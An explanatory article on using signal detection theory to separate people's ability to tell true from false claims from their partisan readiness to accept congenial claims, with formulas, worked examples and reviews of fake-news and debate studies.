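# Truth discernment and partisan acceptance bias in judging claims

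## What is the difference between telling true from false and favouring claims that suit you?

People can misjudge contested factual claims because they are poor at telling true from false, or because they need less convincing to accept a claim that suits their side. A Democrat who believes a false story about a Republican senator may have been unable to tell that it was false, or may have accepted it because it damages a Republican. One wrong verdict is not enough to determine which fault was responsible, and often a count of right and wrong answers isn't either. Psychologists separate the two faults with signal detection theory, a statistical account of decisions based on noisy evidence. Much of the research covered here applies the theory to political headlines, and some applies it to claims about COVID-19 vaccines.

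Discernment is how well a judge separates true claims from false ones. The acceptance threshold is how true a claim must seem before the judge calls it true. A claim is congenial if it favours the judge's party or prior view and uncongenial if it counts against them, whether or not the claim is true. Acceptance bias is the threshold for uncongenial claims minus the threshold for congenial ones. Many psychologists call discernment "truth sensitivity" and acceptance bias "partisan bias" or "myside bias".

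The subject attracts attention because good discernment and strong partisan bias seem to coexist. *Debunking Three Myths About Misinformation*, an article that draws on this framework, argues that people are quite good at telling true from false but still show strong partisan bias. Other psychologists dispute what the conclusion about bias means, partly because they disagree about where to look for it.

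### The four outcomes

When a claim is either true or false and the judge must call it one or the other, four things can happen. Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, use the standard names for them:

| | Judge calls it true | Judge calls it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Claim is true** | Hit | Miss |
| **Claim is false** | False alarm | Correct rejection |

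"True" in the left-hand column means true according to the ground truth, the label researchers use to score the judgments. The hit rate is the share of true claims that the judge calls true, and the false-alarm rate is the share of false claims that the judge calls true. The rest of the table follows from these two rates, since a judge who accepts 84% of the true claims rejects the other 16%.

Neither rate means much without the other. In a memory research example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, a participant studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes" to each one. The participant scores 100%, but may have an excellent memory or may be an amnesiac who says yes to everything. Only a test that mixes in new faces can distinguish the two. Batailler, Brannon and colleagues make the same point about news in *A Signal Detection Approach to Understanding the Identification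 of Fake News*. Someone who calls every article fake will catch all the fake ones, whether or not they can tell fake from real.

The names come from the detection of weak signals, and radar is the classic case. Hanover College's *Signal Detection Theory* describes the round screen of early radar equipment, on which an operator had to decide whether a faint mark was an aircraft or clutter. An operator who reports every flicker misses no aircraft but raises many false alarms. Waiting for near certainty reduces the false alarms but means missing some aircraft. Changing how certain the operator must be reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, whereas a clearer picture can reduce both.

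According to the John Templeton Foundation, the mathematician Jess Marcum laid the groundwork for signal detection theory in a 1947 memorandum on radar detection for the RAND Corporation, a think tank. The theory also has an older root in psychology. Gustav Fechner proposed in 1860 that how heavy a weight feels varies at random from one lift to the next, so the lighter of two similar weights will occasionally feel heavier. A person who then picks the wrong weight is reporting a real but misleading sensation. The radar work reached psychology in the 1950s when, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *John Swets*, the psychologist John Swets applied the ideas of wartime radar experts to the study of human decisions.

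When signal detection theory is applied to factual claims, the noisy quantity is how true a claim seems. True claims seem truer on average, but some false ones are plausible and some true ones sound absurd, so the two groups overlap. Discernment corresponds to the distance between the groups, measured by d′. The threshold, measured separately by c, is how true a claim must seem before the judge says "true".

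### The balanced design

To measure discernment and acceptance bias together, researchers need judges from both sides, and true and false claims that favour each side equally often. The first experiment in *Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, by Gawronski, Ng and Luke, used this design. They collected headlines from the internet and ran a pilot study to confirm which party each one favoured. The final set had 60 headlines, with 15 true and 15 false ones favouring each party. After exclusions, 189 Democrats and 184 Republicans took part. About half of them judged whether each headline was true or false. The others said whether they would share it online, and their answers depended much less on whether it was true.

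Gawronski and his co-authors left out the outlet's name. Many earlier experiments on fake news had shown false headlines with a dubious source and true ones with a mainstream source, so a participant who relied only on trust in familiar newspapers would have seemed good at judging the claims.

The test needs both true and false claims, because a judge could get a perfect score on true claims alone by believing everything, or on false claims alone by believing nothing. The true claims and the false claims must also each include both congenial and uncongenial ones. If all the congenial claims were true and all the uncongenial ones false, a judge who went purely by party would get every item right without considering plausibility. If the pairing were reversed, the same judge would get every item wrong. With equal numbers of all four kinds, this judge scores 50%, the same as guessing, which correctly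 reflects that their judgments don't distinguish true claims from false ones.

Researchers need judges from both parties because headlines differ in ways unrelated to partisanship. If the pro-Republican headlines in a set happened to be more believable and only Republicans judged them, their readiness to accept those headlines would look like favouritism. When Democrats judge the same headlines, each one is congenial for one group and uncongenial for the other, so these differences largely cancel if the groups are similar in size. The design also works outside party politics. In their second study, Hubeny and colleagues instead compared people with favourable and unfavourable attitudes to COVID-19 vaccines, using true and false statements with a pro-vaccine or anti-vaccine slant.

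Studying only false congenial claims, the ones people usually worry about, would reveal very little about why people accept them. Hubeny and colleagues list three possible reasons. A person may be poor at telling true from false, in which case they will also reject many true claims. They may have a low threshold for accepting any claim, in which case they will also accept nearly all the true ones. Or they may have a low threshold for congenial claims in particular, which researchers can see only by comparing the person's responses to congenial and uncongenial claims.

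### A judge whose accuracy hides the favouritism

An invented judge makes the problem concrete. She rules on equal numbers of true and false claims, with these results:

| | True claims she accepts | False claims she accepts | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Congenial** | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| **Uncongenial** | 60% | 20% | 70% |

Suppose a person judges 100 true and 100 false claims that suit her politics, and the same number of each that don't. Among the claims that suit her, she accepts 80 of the true ones and rejects 60 of the false ones. Among the others, she accepts 60 of the true ones and rejects 80 of the false ones. She is right about 140 of the 200 claims in each set, or 70%. But she accepts 60% of the claims that suit her and only 40% of the others, although half of each set is true.

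She makes different kinds of mistakes on the two sides, with 40 false alarms and 20 misses on congenial claims, and 20 false alarms and 40 misses on uncongenial ones. Because she accepts congenial claims more readily, she judges more of the true ones correctly but fewer of the false ones. Her greater suspicion of uncongenial claims has the opposite effect. A second judge who accepted 70% of true claims and 30% of false ones, whichever side they favoured, would have the same 70% accuracy on both sides but no favouritism, so nobody could tell the two judges apart by their accuracy scores.

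The tie depends on the even split between true and false claims. If 80% of the claims of each kind were true, the first judge would be right about 76% of the congenial claims and 64% of the uncongenial ones, with the same habits. Accuracy therefore shifts with the base rate, the share of claims in a set that are true, so a gap in accuracy between the two kinds does not prove that discernment differs. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate, kept separate for each kind of claim, do not depend on the base rate.

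### Shallow thinking and motivated reasoning

Two explanations of why people believe misinformation have dominated the research. On the cognitive account, people fall for false news because they don't think hard enough about it. They accept false claims and reject true ones, regardless of whose side the claims favour. On the motivational account, people judge claims in ways that protect beliefs that matter to their identity. A politician's supporter accepts a flattering story that is false and dismisses a damaging one that is true, and the politician's critics do the reverse.

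For the invented judge, shallower thinking would bring the two rates in each row closer together. She might accept 70% of true congenial claims and 50% of false ones, instead of 80% and 40%. Stronger partisan motives would raise both rates in the congenial row and lower both in the uncongenial row. Both changes can happen in the same person.

Psychologists nonetheless treated the accounts as rivals for some time. In studies that Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published in 2019, participants rated the accuracy of real and fake headlines and took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short measure of how inclined people are to think analytically. Pennycook and Rand reasoned that high scorers should believe less partisan fake news if laziness explained the belief, but more if motivated reasoning did, because they would be better at arguing themselves into the conclusions they wanted. High scorers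 believed less of it, whichever party it favoured, and Pennycook and Rand concluded that lazy thinking mattered more than partisan bias.

Batailler and colleagues reanalysed the data and objected that the motivational prediction concerned only whether reflection makes favouritism stronger. People could favour their own side heavily at every level of reflection, and the test as Pennycook and Rand had framed it would still have counted against the motivational account.

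Pennycook and Rand (2021), in *The Psychology of Fake News*, reviewed evidence that people discern somewhat better when the news suits their politics, even though they also believe more of it overall. They reasoned that if partisanship made people gullible, discernment should be worse for such news. Gawronski, in *Partisan Bias in the Identification of Fake News*, replied that discernment is the wrong measure of partisan bias, which he defines as a greater readiness to accept news that suits one's politics, whether it is real or fake. This tendency can leave discernment unchanged. For example, the invented judge's hit rate exceeds her false-alarm rate by 40 percentage points for both kinds of claim, so comparing her discernment between them would not reveal her bias.

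Gawronski seems clearly right about the measurement. It is harder to say whether the difference in acceptance should be called "bias". In their reply to him, *Lack of partisan bias in the identification of fake (versus real) news* (2021), Pennycook and Rand prefer the neutral phrase "effect of political concordance". Gawronski grants that the effect need not come from motivated reasoning. People may instead use agreement with what they already believe as a cue to truth. The term "acceptance bias" therefore refers to a measured difference between two thresholds, and motivated reasoning is one possible cause of that difference.

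### Why AI developers need to know which fault their judges have

The same distinction matters to companies that train AI systems on human judgments. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards answers they rate highly. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* that this method relies on people noticing the model's errors, which becomes harder once the model's knowledge exceeds theirs.

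One proposed remedy is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question and a human judge decides between them. Its proponents hope that an opponent can expose a falsehood more easily than a dishonest debater can defend it. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an assigned answer that may be wrong. In the version that Rahman and colleagues used, the consultant argued for the right answer half the time, and judges could question the AI systems under both protocols. In the experiments reported in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time.

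That argument is about discernment, and it doesn't establish that the judge holds both debaters to the same standard. Rahman and colleagues criticize earlier work on debate for ignoring judges' prior beliefs. Being right in general offers little protection against bias. They note that a judge who correctly believes that masks help against COVID-19 may still struggle with the specific claim that cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones.

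If the invented judge decided debates about whether claims are true, with the same acceptance rates as before, the debater on the side she prefers would win 60% of the time, although that side is right only half the time. Training that rewards debaters for winning would then partly reward them for telling her what she likes to hear. A judge with weaker discernment and no favouritism, who accepts 60% of true claims and 40% of false ones whether or not they suit her, would be wrong more often, in 40% of cases against 30%, but would give neither side an advantage.

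A developer would have to treat these two judges differently. Hiring more people who share the first judge's politics would not change the 60% advantage, but adding equally partisan judges from the opposite camp could cancel it out in the average. Neither step would make any individual judge better at telling true from false. The developer would need to give judges better evidence or a procedure that exposes flaws in arguments to do that. Hubeny and colleagues warn that measures which improve discernment would probably do little for people with a strong bias.

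## How are discernment and acceptance bias calculated?

Researchers calculate discernment and acceptance bias from hit rates and false-alarm rates. To convert these rates into discernment and a threshold, they need a model of how a judge's impression of a claim becomes a verdict.

### Two bell curves and a cut-off

Signal detection theory represents how true a claim seems to the judge as a single number. Across many claims, these numbers form one bell curve, or normal distribution, for true claims and another, centred lower, for false claims. In the standard version, both curves have the same standard deviation, a measure of width, which serves as the unit of the scale. The judge's threshold is a cut-off on that scale.

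The distance between the centres of the two curves is d′, and c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. When c = 0, the cut-off is where the curves cross. A positive c means the judge is stricter, and a negative c means the judge is more lenient.

The hit rate H is the part of the true curve that lies above the cut-off, and the false-alarm rate FA is the part of the false curve that lies above it. The true curve's centre is d′/2 above the halfway point and the false curve's centre is d′/2 below it, so

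H = Φ(d′/2 − c)

FA = Φ(−d′/2 − c)

Here Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below x.

Researchers know H and FA from an experiment and want d′ and c, so they have to run the calculation backwards. The function z reverses Φ by taking a share and returning the point on the standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it. Half the curve lies below its centre, so z(50%) = 0. About 84% lies below the point one standard deviation above the centre, so z(84%) is about 1 and, by symmetry, z(16%) is about −1. The same change in percentage points changes z more near 0% or 100% than near 50%. A rise from 50% to 59% adds 0.23 to z, whereas a rise from 90% to 99% adds 1.04.

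Applying z to the two equations gives z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(FA) = −d′/2 − c. If we subtract the second from the first, c drops out. If we add them, d′ drops out. This leaves the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½[z(H) + z(FA)]

Gawronski and colleagues calculated d′ and c twice for every participant, once from the congenial headlines and once from the uncongenial ones. The difference between the two thresholds is the acceptance bias:

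acceptance bias = c(uncongenial) − c(congenial)

It is positive when the judge demands more of claims that count against her side.

### The invented judge, worked through

The judge from the previous section accepts 80% of true and 40% of false congenial claims, and 60% of true and 20% of false uncongenial claims.

| | z(H) | z(FA) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Congenial** | 0.84 | −0.25 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
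| **Uncongenial** | 0.25 | −0.84 | 1.09 | +0.29 |

Her discernment is the same for both kinds of claim. Her acceptance bias is 0.59 (the unrounded thresholds are ±0.294). Both numbers are in standard deviations of how true a claim seems, so we can compare them directly. Whether a claim suits her side affects her verdicts a little more than half as much as whether it is true.

The result depends on how researchers group the claims. In *The Political (A)Symmetry of Metacognitive Insight Into Detecting Misinformation*, Geers, Fischer and colleagues grouped political statements in two ways. The first was by congeniality, as here. The second also considered whether the statement was true. They called a statement "concordant" if a partisan leaning would push the judge towards the right answer, and "discordant" if it would push her towards the wrong one. Concordant statements are therefore true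 ones that favour her side and false ones that favour the other.

The invented judge is right about 80% of concordant claims and 60% of discordant ones. Her d′ is 1.68 for concordant claims and 0.51 for discordant ones, and c is zero for both. The difference in d′, 1.18, is exactly twice her acceptance bias. Her answers are the same as before, but grouping the claims this way makes her favouritism look like a difference in discernment. A report that people discern worse when the truth is unwelcome may therefore describe the same behaviour as a report that they have an acceptance bias, so readers have to check how the claims were grouped before treating the two as separate findings.

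### Why accuracy barely registers a moderate bias

Suppose we keep this judge's d′ at 1.09 and change only her thresholds. On a balanced set her accuracy would be:

| c, congenial | c, uncongenial | Acceptance bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 70.8% |
| −0.29 | +0.29 | 0.59 | 70.0% |
| −1 | +1 | 2 | 63.2% |

Her actual bias lowers her accuracy by less than one percentage point because the two curves cross at c = 0. If she lowers the cut-off slightly from there, she accepts some more true claims and almost exactly as many more false ones, so her gains and losses nearly cancel. Further out, the curves differ more in height, so each additional step reduces accuracy more. At first the loss grows roughly with the square of the distance from the crossing point. Moving the thresholds from ±0.29 to ±1, a bit over three times as far, makes the loss more than nine times as large.

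Accuracy on a balanced set is therefore mostly a measure of discernment, as long as thresholds stay moderate. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 lie-detection experiments with 32,776 judgments of truths and lies, found an almost perfect correlation between percent correct and signal detection's measure of sensitivity. This supports using accuracy when the only goal is to rank judges by discernment, but even the ranking becomes unreliable when thresholds are extreme. A researcher who saw the 63.2% accuracy and assumed neutral thresholds would infer a d′ of 0.68 instead of 1.09.

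An unbalanced set changes this, but only if the base rate differs between congenial and uncongenial claims. In the previous section's example, where 80% of both kinds were true, her scores of 76% and 64% still average 70%. Now suppose that 80% of the congenial claims are true and only 20% of the uncongenial ones. She scores 76% on both. If we swap the base rates, she scores 64% on both. An unbiased judge with the same d′ scores 70.8% in every one of these sets. So the same acceptance bias can add about five points to a judge's accuracy or take away about seven, depending on which side happens to have more of the truth in the researcher's sample. (This is also one reason why psychologists disagree about whether the bias is irrational.)

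### Rates of 0% and 100%

The formulas don't give a finite result when a judge accepts all or none of the claims in a category, because z(100%) is infinite and z(0%) is minus infinity. This happens often when there are few claims. The invented judge would accept every true congenial claim about 33% of the time if there were five, and about 4% of the time if there were 15.

The usual correction replaces a rate of 0 with 1/(2N) and a rate of 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of claims behind the rate. This in effect treats the judge as having made half an error. Gawronski and colleagues had 15 headlines per category, so they replaced 0 with 1/30 and 1 with 29/30. They had not foreseen the problem when they preregistered their first experiment, but they included the correction in the plans for the later ones. Batailler and colleagues mention the alternative of adding 0.5 to every cell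 of the table of outcomes, whether or not any cell is empty.

The correction has a large effect on scores when there are few claims. A judge who makes no mistakes gets the maximum d′, which is 2.30 if each rate rests on four claims, 3.67 if it rests on 15 and 4.65 if it rests on 50. Acceptance bias has the same maximums, which a judge reaches by accepting every congenial claim and rejecting every uncongenial one. Researchers therefore can't compare extreme scores between studies with different numbers of claims, and the most partisan judges will look less extreme than they are. Excluding these judges is no better, because it removes the people whose behaviour is most pronounced.

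### The same quantities from a regression

Researchers can avoid the correction by modelling the individual verdicts instead of each judge's rates. Let T be +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one, and let G be +½ for a congenial claim and −½ for an uncongenial one. A probit regression, which passes a weighted sum through Φ to get a probability, then has the form

P(accept) = Φ(b0 + b1T + b2G + b3TG)

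The coefficients translate directly into the quantities above:

- b1 is discernment, averaged over the two kinds of claim.
- b2 is acceptance bias.
- b3 is the change in discernment with congeniality, d′ for congenial claims minus d′ for uncongenial ones.
- b0 is the judge's general readiness to accept claims, which is the average of her two thresholds with the sign reversed.

The invented judge has b0 = 0, b1 = 1.09, b2 = 0.59 and b3 = 0. For a true congenial claim, the weighted sum is 0.547 + 0.294 = 0.84, so her hit rate is Φ(0.84), or 80%.

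The ±½ coding affects what b1 and b2 measure. Many researchers would by habit code false as 0 and true as 1, and uncongenial as 0 and congenial as 1. The model would fit the data equally well, but b1 would be discernment for uncongenial claims only, and b2 would be the effect of congeniality on false claims only. This effect equals acceptance bias only if discernment is the same for congenial and uncongenial claims, which is usually part of what the researcher wants to find out.

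In *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2022) fitted a model of this type to the verdicts of 760 Americans on 32 headlines each. For participants who had no time limit and were judging headlines they had not seen before, the coefficient for whether the headline was true was 1.44 and the intercept was −0.39. The intercept is on the scale of b0, so the negative value means that participants had a strict threshold and tended to call headlines false. The coefficient for congeniality is not in the same units as b2 here, because they measured congeniality in six steps, from strongly uncongenial to strongly congenial, and rescaled it.

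### Random effects for judges and claims

A regression on raw verdicts has to account for clustering, because each judge rules on many claims and many judges rule on the same claim. Random effects do this by giving each judge and each claim its own adjustment. These adjustments are assumed to follow a bell curve whose width the model estimates.

Adjusting b0 for each judge allows some people to be more credulous than others, and adjusting b1 and b2 allows them to differ in discernment and acceptance bias. Adjusting b0 for each claim allows some claims to be more believable than others, regardless of whether they are true. In the balanced design, each claim is congenial to one party and uncongenial to the other, so claims can also differ in b2, meaning that some divide the parties more sharply. They can't have their own b1, because each claim is either true or false. Sultan and colleagues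 used the simplest version, which adjusts only the intercept for each participant and headline.

The adjustments for claims affect how far a result generalizes. When researchers calculate d′ and c for each participant and then compare averages, as Gawronski and colleagues did, the margin of error covers how results might vary with new participants judging the same 60 headlines, but not how they might vary with different headlines. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) describes the equivalent problem in research on lying, where some people look dishonest whatever they say, and a few of them can produce an apparent effect in an experiment with few speakers.

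A single judge's scores are also very noisy. If the invented judge rules on 15 claims of each of the four kinds, the standard error of her acceptance bias is about 0.35. A 95% interval around 0.59 would then run from roughly −0.1 to 1.3, so 60 verdicts would not be enough to show that she is biased at all. A model with random effects reduces this noise by pulling each judge's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when the judge has given fewer verdicts. Zloteanu and Vuorre point out that this makes the correction for rates of 0 and 1 unnecessary, since the estimate for a judge with no misses also draws on the other judges' verdicts.

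When claims differ in believability, pooling the verdicts gives a lower d′ than a mixed model does, because those differences widen both curves and make them overlap more. If believability varies between claims with a standard deviation of 0.5, a judge whose d′ is 1.09 in the mixed model will have a d′ of only 0.98 according to her pooled rates. Neither number is wrong, but a higher d′ in a study that used the mixed model doesn't by itself show that its participants were better at discerning.

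### Graded ratings and ROC curves

Many researchers ask participants to rate a claim's accuracy on a scale, for instance from 1 to 7, instead of judging it true or false. One way to calculate d′ from these ratings is to split the scale in two. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment*, for example, counted ratings from 6 to 10 as "true" and then calculated d′ in the usual way. This method is simple, but it treats a hesitant 6 and a confident 10 as the same answer.

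The alternative uses all the ratings. In signal detection terms, a person who rates claims from 1 to 7 has six cut-offs instead of one, and each gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. *Mean rating difference scores are poor measures of discernment* (Higham, Modirrousta-Galian and Seabrooke, 2023) gives an example in which d′ is 1 and the cut-offs are one standard deviation apart. If only a 7 counts as "true", the hit rate is 2.3% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. If 6 and 7 both count, the rates are 15.9% and 2.3%. If 5 counts as well, they are 50% and 15.9%. Both rates keep rising as lower ratings are included, and reach 100% when every rating counts.

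Plotting these pairs, with false alarms on the horizontal axis and hits on the vertical one, produces a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A judge who can't tell true from false has equal hit and false alarm rates at every cut-off, so her points lie on the diagonal. The better her discernment, the further the curve bows above the diagonal. Stricter judging moves the points along the curve towards the bottom left, and more lenient judging moves them towards the top right.

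The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes the bow in one number, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect discernment. It is the probability that the judge rated a randomly chosen true claim higher than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Under the standard model, a d′ of 1.09 corresponds to an AUC of 0.78.

Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, measured the threshold from graded ratings with an index called B″D, which they calculated at each scale point and then averaged. It runs from −1, for someone who rates everything as true, to +1, for someone who rates everything as false. The invented judge, with her single cut-off, would score −0.45 on congenial claims and +0.45 on uncongenial ones. This difference of 0.91 represents the same favouritism as her difference of 0.59 in c, so the two indices are not interchangeable.

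### What goes wrong with differences between mean ratings

A more popular way to measure discernment from graded ratings is to take the average rating of the true claims and subtract the average rating of the false ones. It seems safe, because a judge who becomes more sceptical of everything should lower both averages equally and leave the difference alone. Higham and colleagues show that this is not so. They calculated the averages for three configurations of the six cut-offs, with d′ fixed at 1:

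| Position of the cut-offs | Mean, true claims | Mean, false claims | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out around the crossing point | 4.50 | 3.50 | 1.00 |
| Shifted towards strictness | 2.75 | 1.56 | 1.18 |
| Bunched at the crossing point | 5.09 | 2.91 | 2.18 |

The third judge gives mostly 1s and 7s. She is no better than the first at telling true from false, but her score is more than twice as high.

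The difference between the two means depends on where the cut-offs are because it equals the sum, over the six cut-offs, of the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. With a d′ of 1, that gap is largest, at 38 percentage points, when the cut-off is at the crossing point, and it shrinks towards zero as the cut-off moves away in either direction. The sum is therefore almost 2.3 (6 × 0.38) when all six cut-offs are near the crossing point, and much smaller when they are spread out. Higham and colleagues found that the AUC varied by only 0.019 across the three cases.

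The problem can affect real conclusions. Higham and colleagues examined ratings that people gave before and after playing *Bad News*, an online game meant to protect them against misinformation. The difference between means grew after the game, but they found that the AUC hardly changed (0.82 before, 0.83 after) and that the players became stricter. This finding is part of a wider dispute about such games.

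The same mistake can occur with yes-or-no verdicts, because the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate is the difference between two means on a two-point scale. With d′ at 1.09, that difference is 42 percentage points at c = 0 and 26 points at c = 1. A judge who is neutral about congenial claims (c = 0) and strict about uncongenial ones (c = 1) therefore seems much better at discerning when claims are congenial, although her d′ is identical for both. The first section's judge showed no such difference only because her two thresholds are equally far from zero. Whenever a study measures "discernment" as a difference between ratings or acceptance rates, and compares it between congenial and uncongenial claims, part of the result may be acceptance bias.

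### When the curves differ in width

The formulas for d′ and c assume that impressions of true claims vary as much as impressions of false ones, but there is no reason they should. A set of false headlines might range from plausible to absurd while the true ones are all fairly similar, or the other way round.

If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, although it is meant to be independent of it. Suppose the curve for false claims has a width of 1, and the curve for true claims has a width of 1.5 and a centre 1.2 units higher. A judge whose threshold is at the centre of the false curve accepts 78.8% of true claims and 50% of false ones, which gives a d′ of 0.80. If she raises the threshold by one unit, she accepts 55.3% and 15.9%, and d′ becomes 1.13. If she uses the lower threshold for congenial claims and the higher one for uncongenial claims, she will seem to discern less well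 among congenial claims, even though only her threshold differs. If the curve for false claims were the wider one, she would seem to discern better among congenial claims.

The cut-off also becomes a less sensible rule when the curves differ in width. According to *Fairness On The Ground* (2021), which applies signal detection theory to human decisions about online posts, equal widths ensure that the probability of a positive case rises steadily with the signal. In the example just given, the curve for true claims is wider, so it is also the higher one at the far left. Below a certain point, the less true a claim seems, the more likely it is to be true. *Fairness On The Ground* also warns that the standard model gives wrong thresholds when the impressions don't form two simple humps.

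Yes-or-no verdicts can't show whether the bell curves are equally wide. They yield two rates for each kind of claim, and the model has two unknowns, d′ and c, so it always fits perfectly. With graded ratings, researchers can check the widths by plotting z(H) against z(FA) for the different cut-offs. Equally wide curves give a straight line with a slope of 1; in the example the slope would be 0.67. Researchers who find a slope other than 1 can use a version of the model with unequal widths, which Batailler and colleagues mention but did not use, or report the AUC, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curves. *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart*, a study of how well people separate verified from unverified conspiracies, gives this as a reason for preferring the AUC to d′.

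The AUC avoids dependence on the judge's threshold only when the ratings are graded. A single cut-off gives only one point to plot, and the area under the two straight lines joining it to the lower-left and upper-right corners equals accuracy on a balanced set. For the hypothetical judge, this area is 0.70 and depends on her threshold.

### A moved cut-off or a changed impression

Even if all the assumptions hold, c measures acceptance bias only as the position of the cut-off relative to the two curves, so it changes when either the cut-off or the curves move.

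The invented judge could have arrived at her numbers in two ways. She might form the same impressions of congenial and uncongenial claims but apply a cut-off that is 0.59 lower to the congenial ones. Or she might apply one cut-off to all claims, but congenial claims, whether true or false, seem 0.59 truer to her. Both would produce the same hit rates and false-alarm rates, and hence the same d′, c and regression coefficient b2, so more verdicts of the same type would not help to decide between them.

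In *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*, Witt, Taylor and colleagues demonstrated this with the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards than when they point inwards. They simulated observers who judged whether a line was long or short, all using a fixed cut-off of 6 cm. Only the perceived length changed with the tails, yet the illusion changed c and not d′. A researcher who took c to measure the observers' strategy would have wrongly concluded that they saw the lines correctly and changed their standard for calling one long. Witt and colleagues found this error in several published studies of perception.

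Batailler and colleagues similarly point out that seeing a headline before may make people more lenient, or it may make the headline seem truer while the cut-off stays the same. Congeniality could also have either effect. When psychologists write that partisans have "a lower threshold" for congenial news, the data support this only in the sense that c is lower.

The two accounts would probably call for different remedies. Someone who applies a laxer standard to claims that favor her side might be able to correct this if it were pointed out. But if those claims seem truer to her, she is already applying one standard as far as she can tell, so asking her to be even-handed would give her nothing to change. To tell these cases apart, researchers need evidence beyond people's judgments of the claims.

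## Do people discern less well when a claim suits their side?

A judge can have a lower threshold for congenial claims and still discern true from false equally well, but people may also check a claim less carefully when they like what it says. They would then overlook flaws in false congenial claims, the two bell curves would move closer together, and d′ would be lower for congenial claims than for uncongenial ones. Discernment could instead be better for congenial claims, because partisans may follow news that flatters their own side more closely, and the extra knowledge would help them spot the false items in it.

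Researchers compare the same people's d′ for claims that suit their side and claims that don't. The differences are mostly small and vary in direction. Acceptance bias in the same data is usually much larger.

### Headlines with their sources attached

The two studies by Pennycook and Rand that started the dispute had about 800 and 2,600 participants, who rated the accuracy of each headline on a four-point scale. Batailler and colleagues converted each rating into a judgment of real or fake, then calculated d′ and c separately for politically congenial and uncongenial headlines. In both studies, participants were better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the headlines suited their politics, but they were also more willing to accept those headlines, whether real or fake.

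| | Effect of congeniality on d′ | Effect of congeniality on c |
|---|---|---|
| **Study 1** | .044 | .088 |
| **Study 2** | .004 | .028 |
| **Both combined** | .010 | .040 |

The numbers in the table are values of generalized eta squared, the share of all variation in scores, including variation between people, that is associated with congeniality. In the combined data, this share is four times as large for c as for d′. But eta squared is a squared measure, so the effect of congeniality on c is only about twice its effect on d′, relative to the spread of the scores. Chance also makes d′ vary more than c, because d′ is the difference between z(H) and z(FA), whereas c is half their sum. The two effects may therefore have been closer on the scale of how true a claim seems than the table suggests.

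These results count against the idea that people become careless with news they like, at least if carelessness lowers d′. They are weaker evidence that congeniality improves discernment. The effect on d′ in the second study was less than a tenth of its size in the first, and Batailler and colleagues warn that both studies used very few headlines. With so few, one or two unusual headlines can produce a difference. Participants also saw each headline's source, which may have been a more useful clue for some headlines than for others.

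Cognitive reflection may help explain why discernment might have been better for congenial headlines. People who scored higher on the Cognitive Reflection Test discerned better in general, and in the first study this advantage was larger for congenial headlines. Batailler and colleagues suggest that reflective people may follow politics more closely and mostly read news from their own side. They offer this explanation tentatively because the interaction was tiny and not significant in the second study.

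### Headlines without sources

The first experiment by Gawronski and colleagues avoids several of these problems because it used 60 headlines and showed them without sources. They left out headlines that reported what somebody had said, because participants could judge either whether the person said it or whether it was true. They also dropped true headlines that seemed too widely known, and matched the pro-Democratic and pro-Republican ones for familiarity so that neither party had an easier set.

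Congeniality had no detectable effect on d′ (F < 1, where F compares a difference with what chance would be expected to produce). Its effect on the threshold was very large among the 185 people who judged whether the headlines were true (F = 260, partial eta squared = .586).

The .586 is not comparable with the .040 in Batailler and colleagues' analysis. It is a partial eta squared, which leaves out stable differences between people and so comes out higher for the same data. As a partial eta squared, the combined threshold effect in Pennycook and Rand's data is about .14, still far below .586. Part of the gap probably comes from the number of headlines, since more verdicts per person mean less noise in each score. Gawronski and colleagues also kept only headlines that both parties saw as clearly partisan, which should make congeniality matter more.

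If acceptance bias follows a bell curve across people, the F statistics imply that about 88% of those who judged truth had a positive score. On the same assumption, the split between people who discerned better among congenial headlines and those who discerned better among uncongenial ones was at most 52 to 48.

The average scores from the truth judgments in their fourth experiment show what this combination looks like in practice. Average d′ was 0.58 for congenial headlines and 0.55 for uncongenial ones, while average c was −0.23 and 0.57. A judge with exactly these scores would accept the following shares:

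| | True headlines accepted | False headlines accepted |
|---|---|---|
| **Congenial** | 70% | 48% |
| **Uncongenial** | 38% | 20% |

She is more likely to believe a false headline that suits her than a true one that doesn't. Her acceptance bias is 0.80 and her average d′ is 0.56, so congeniality affects her verdicts about 1.4 times as much as truth does. Psychologists sometimes call this concordance over truth. It compares the sizes of two effects in the regression from the previous section, congeniality (b2) and truth (b1). Whether she discerns less well when a claim is congenial depends on the interaction between them, b3, which is close to zero here.

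### Sharing decisions

The other 188 participants in the first experiment said whether they would share each headline. Their discernment was much lower. The confidence intervals for d′ included zero for both congenial and uncongenial headlines, so Gawronski and colleagues found no sign that these participants were more likely to share true headlines than false ones. Their thresholds were higher, meaning that they were more reluctant to share a headline than the other group was to call one true. The effect of congeniality on the threshold was about as strong as it was for truth judgments (partial eta squared .458) and did not differ significantly between the two groups.

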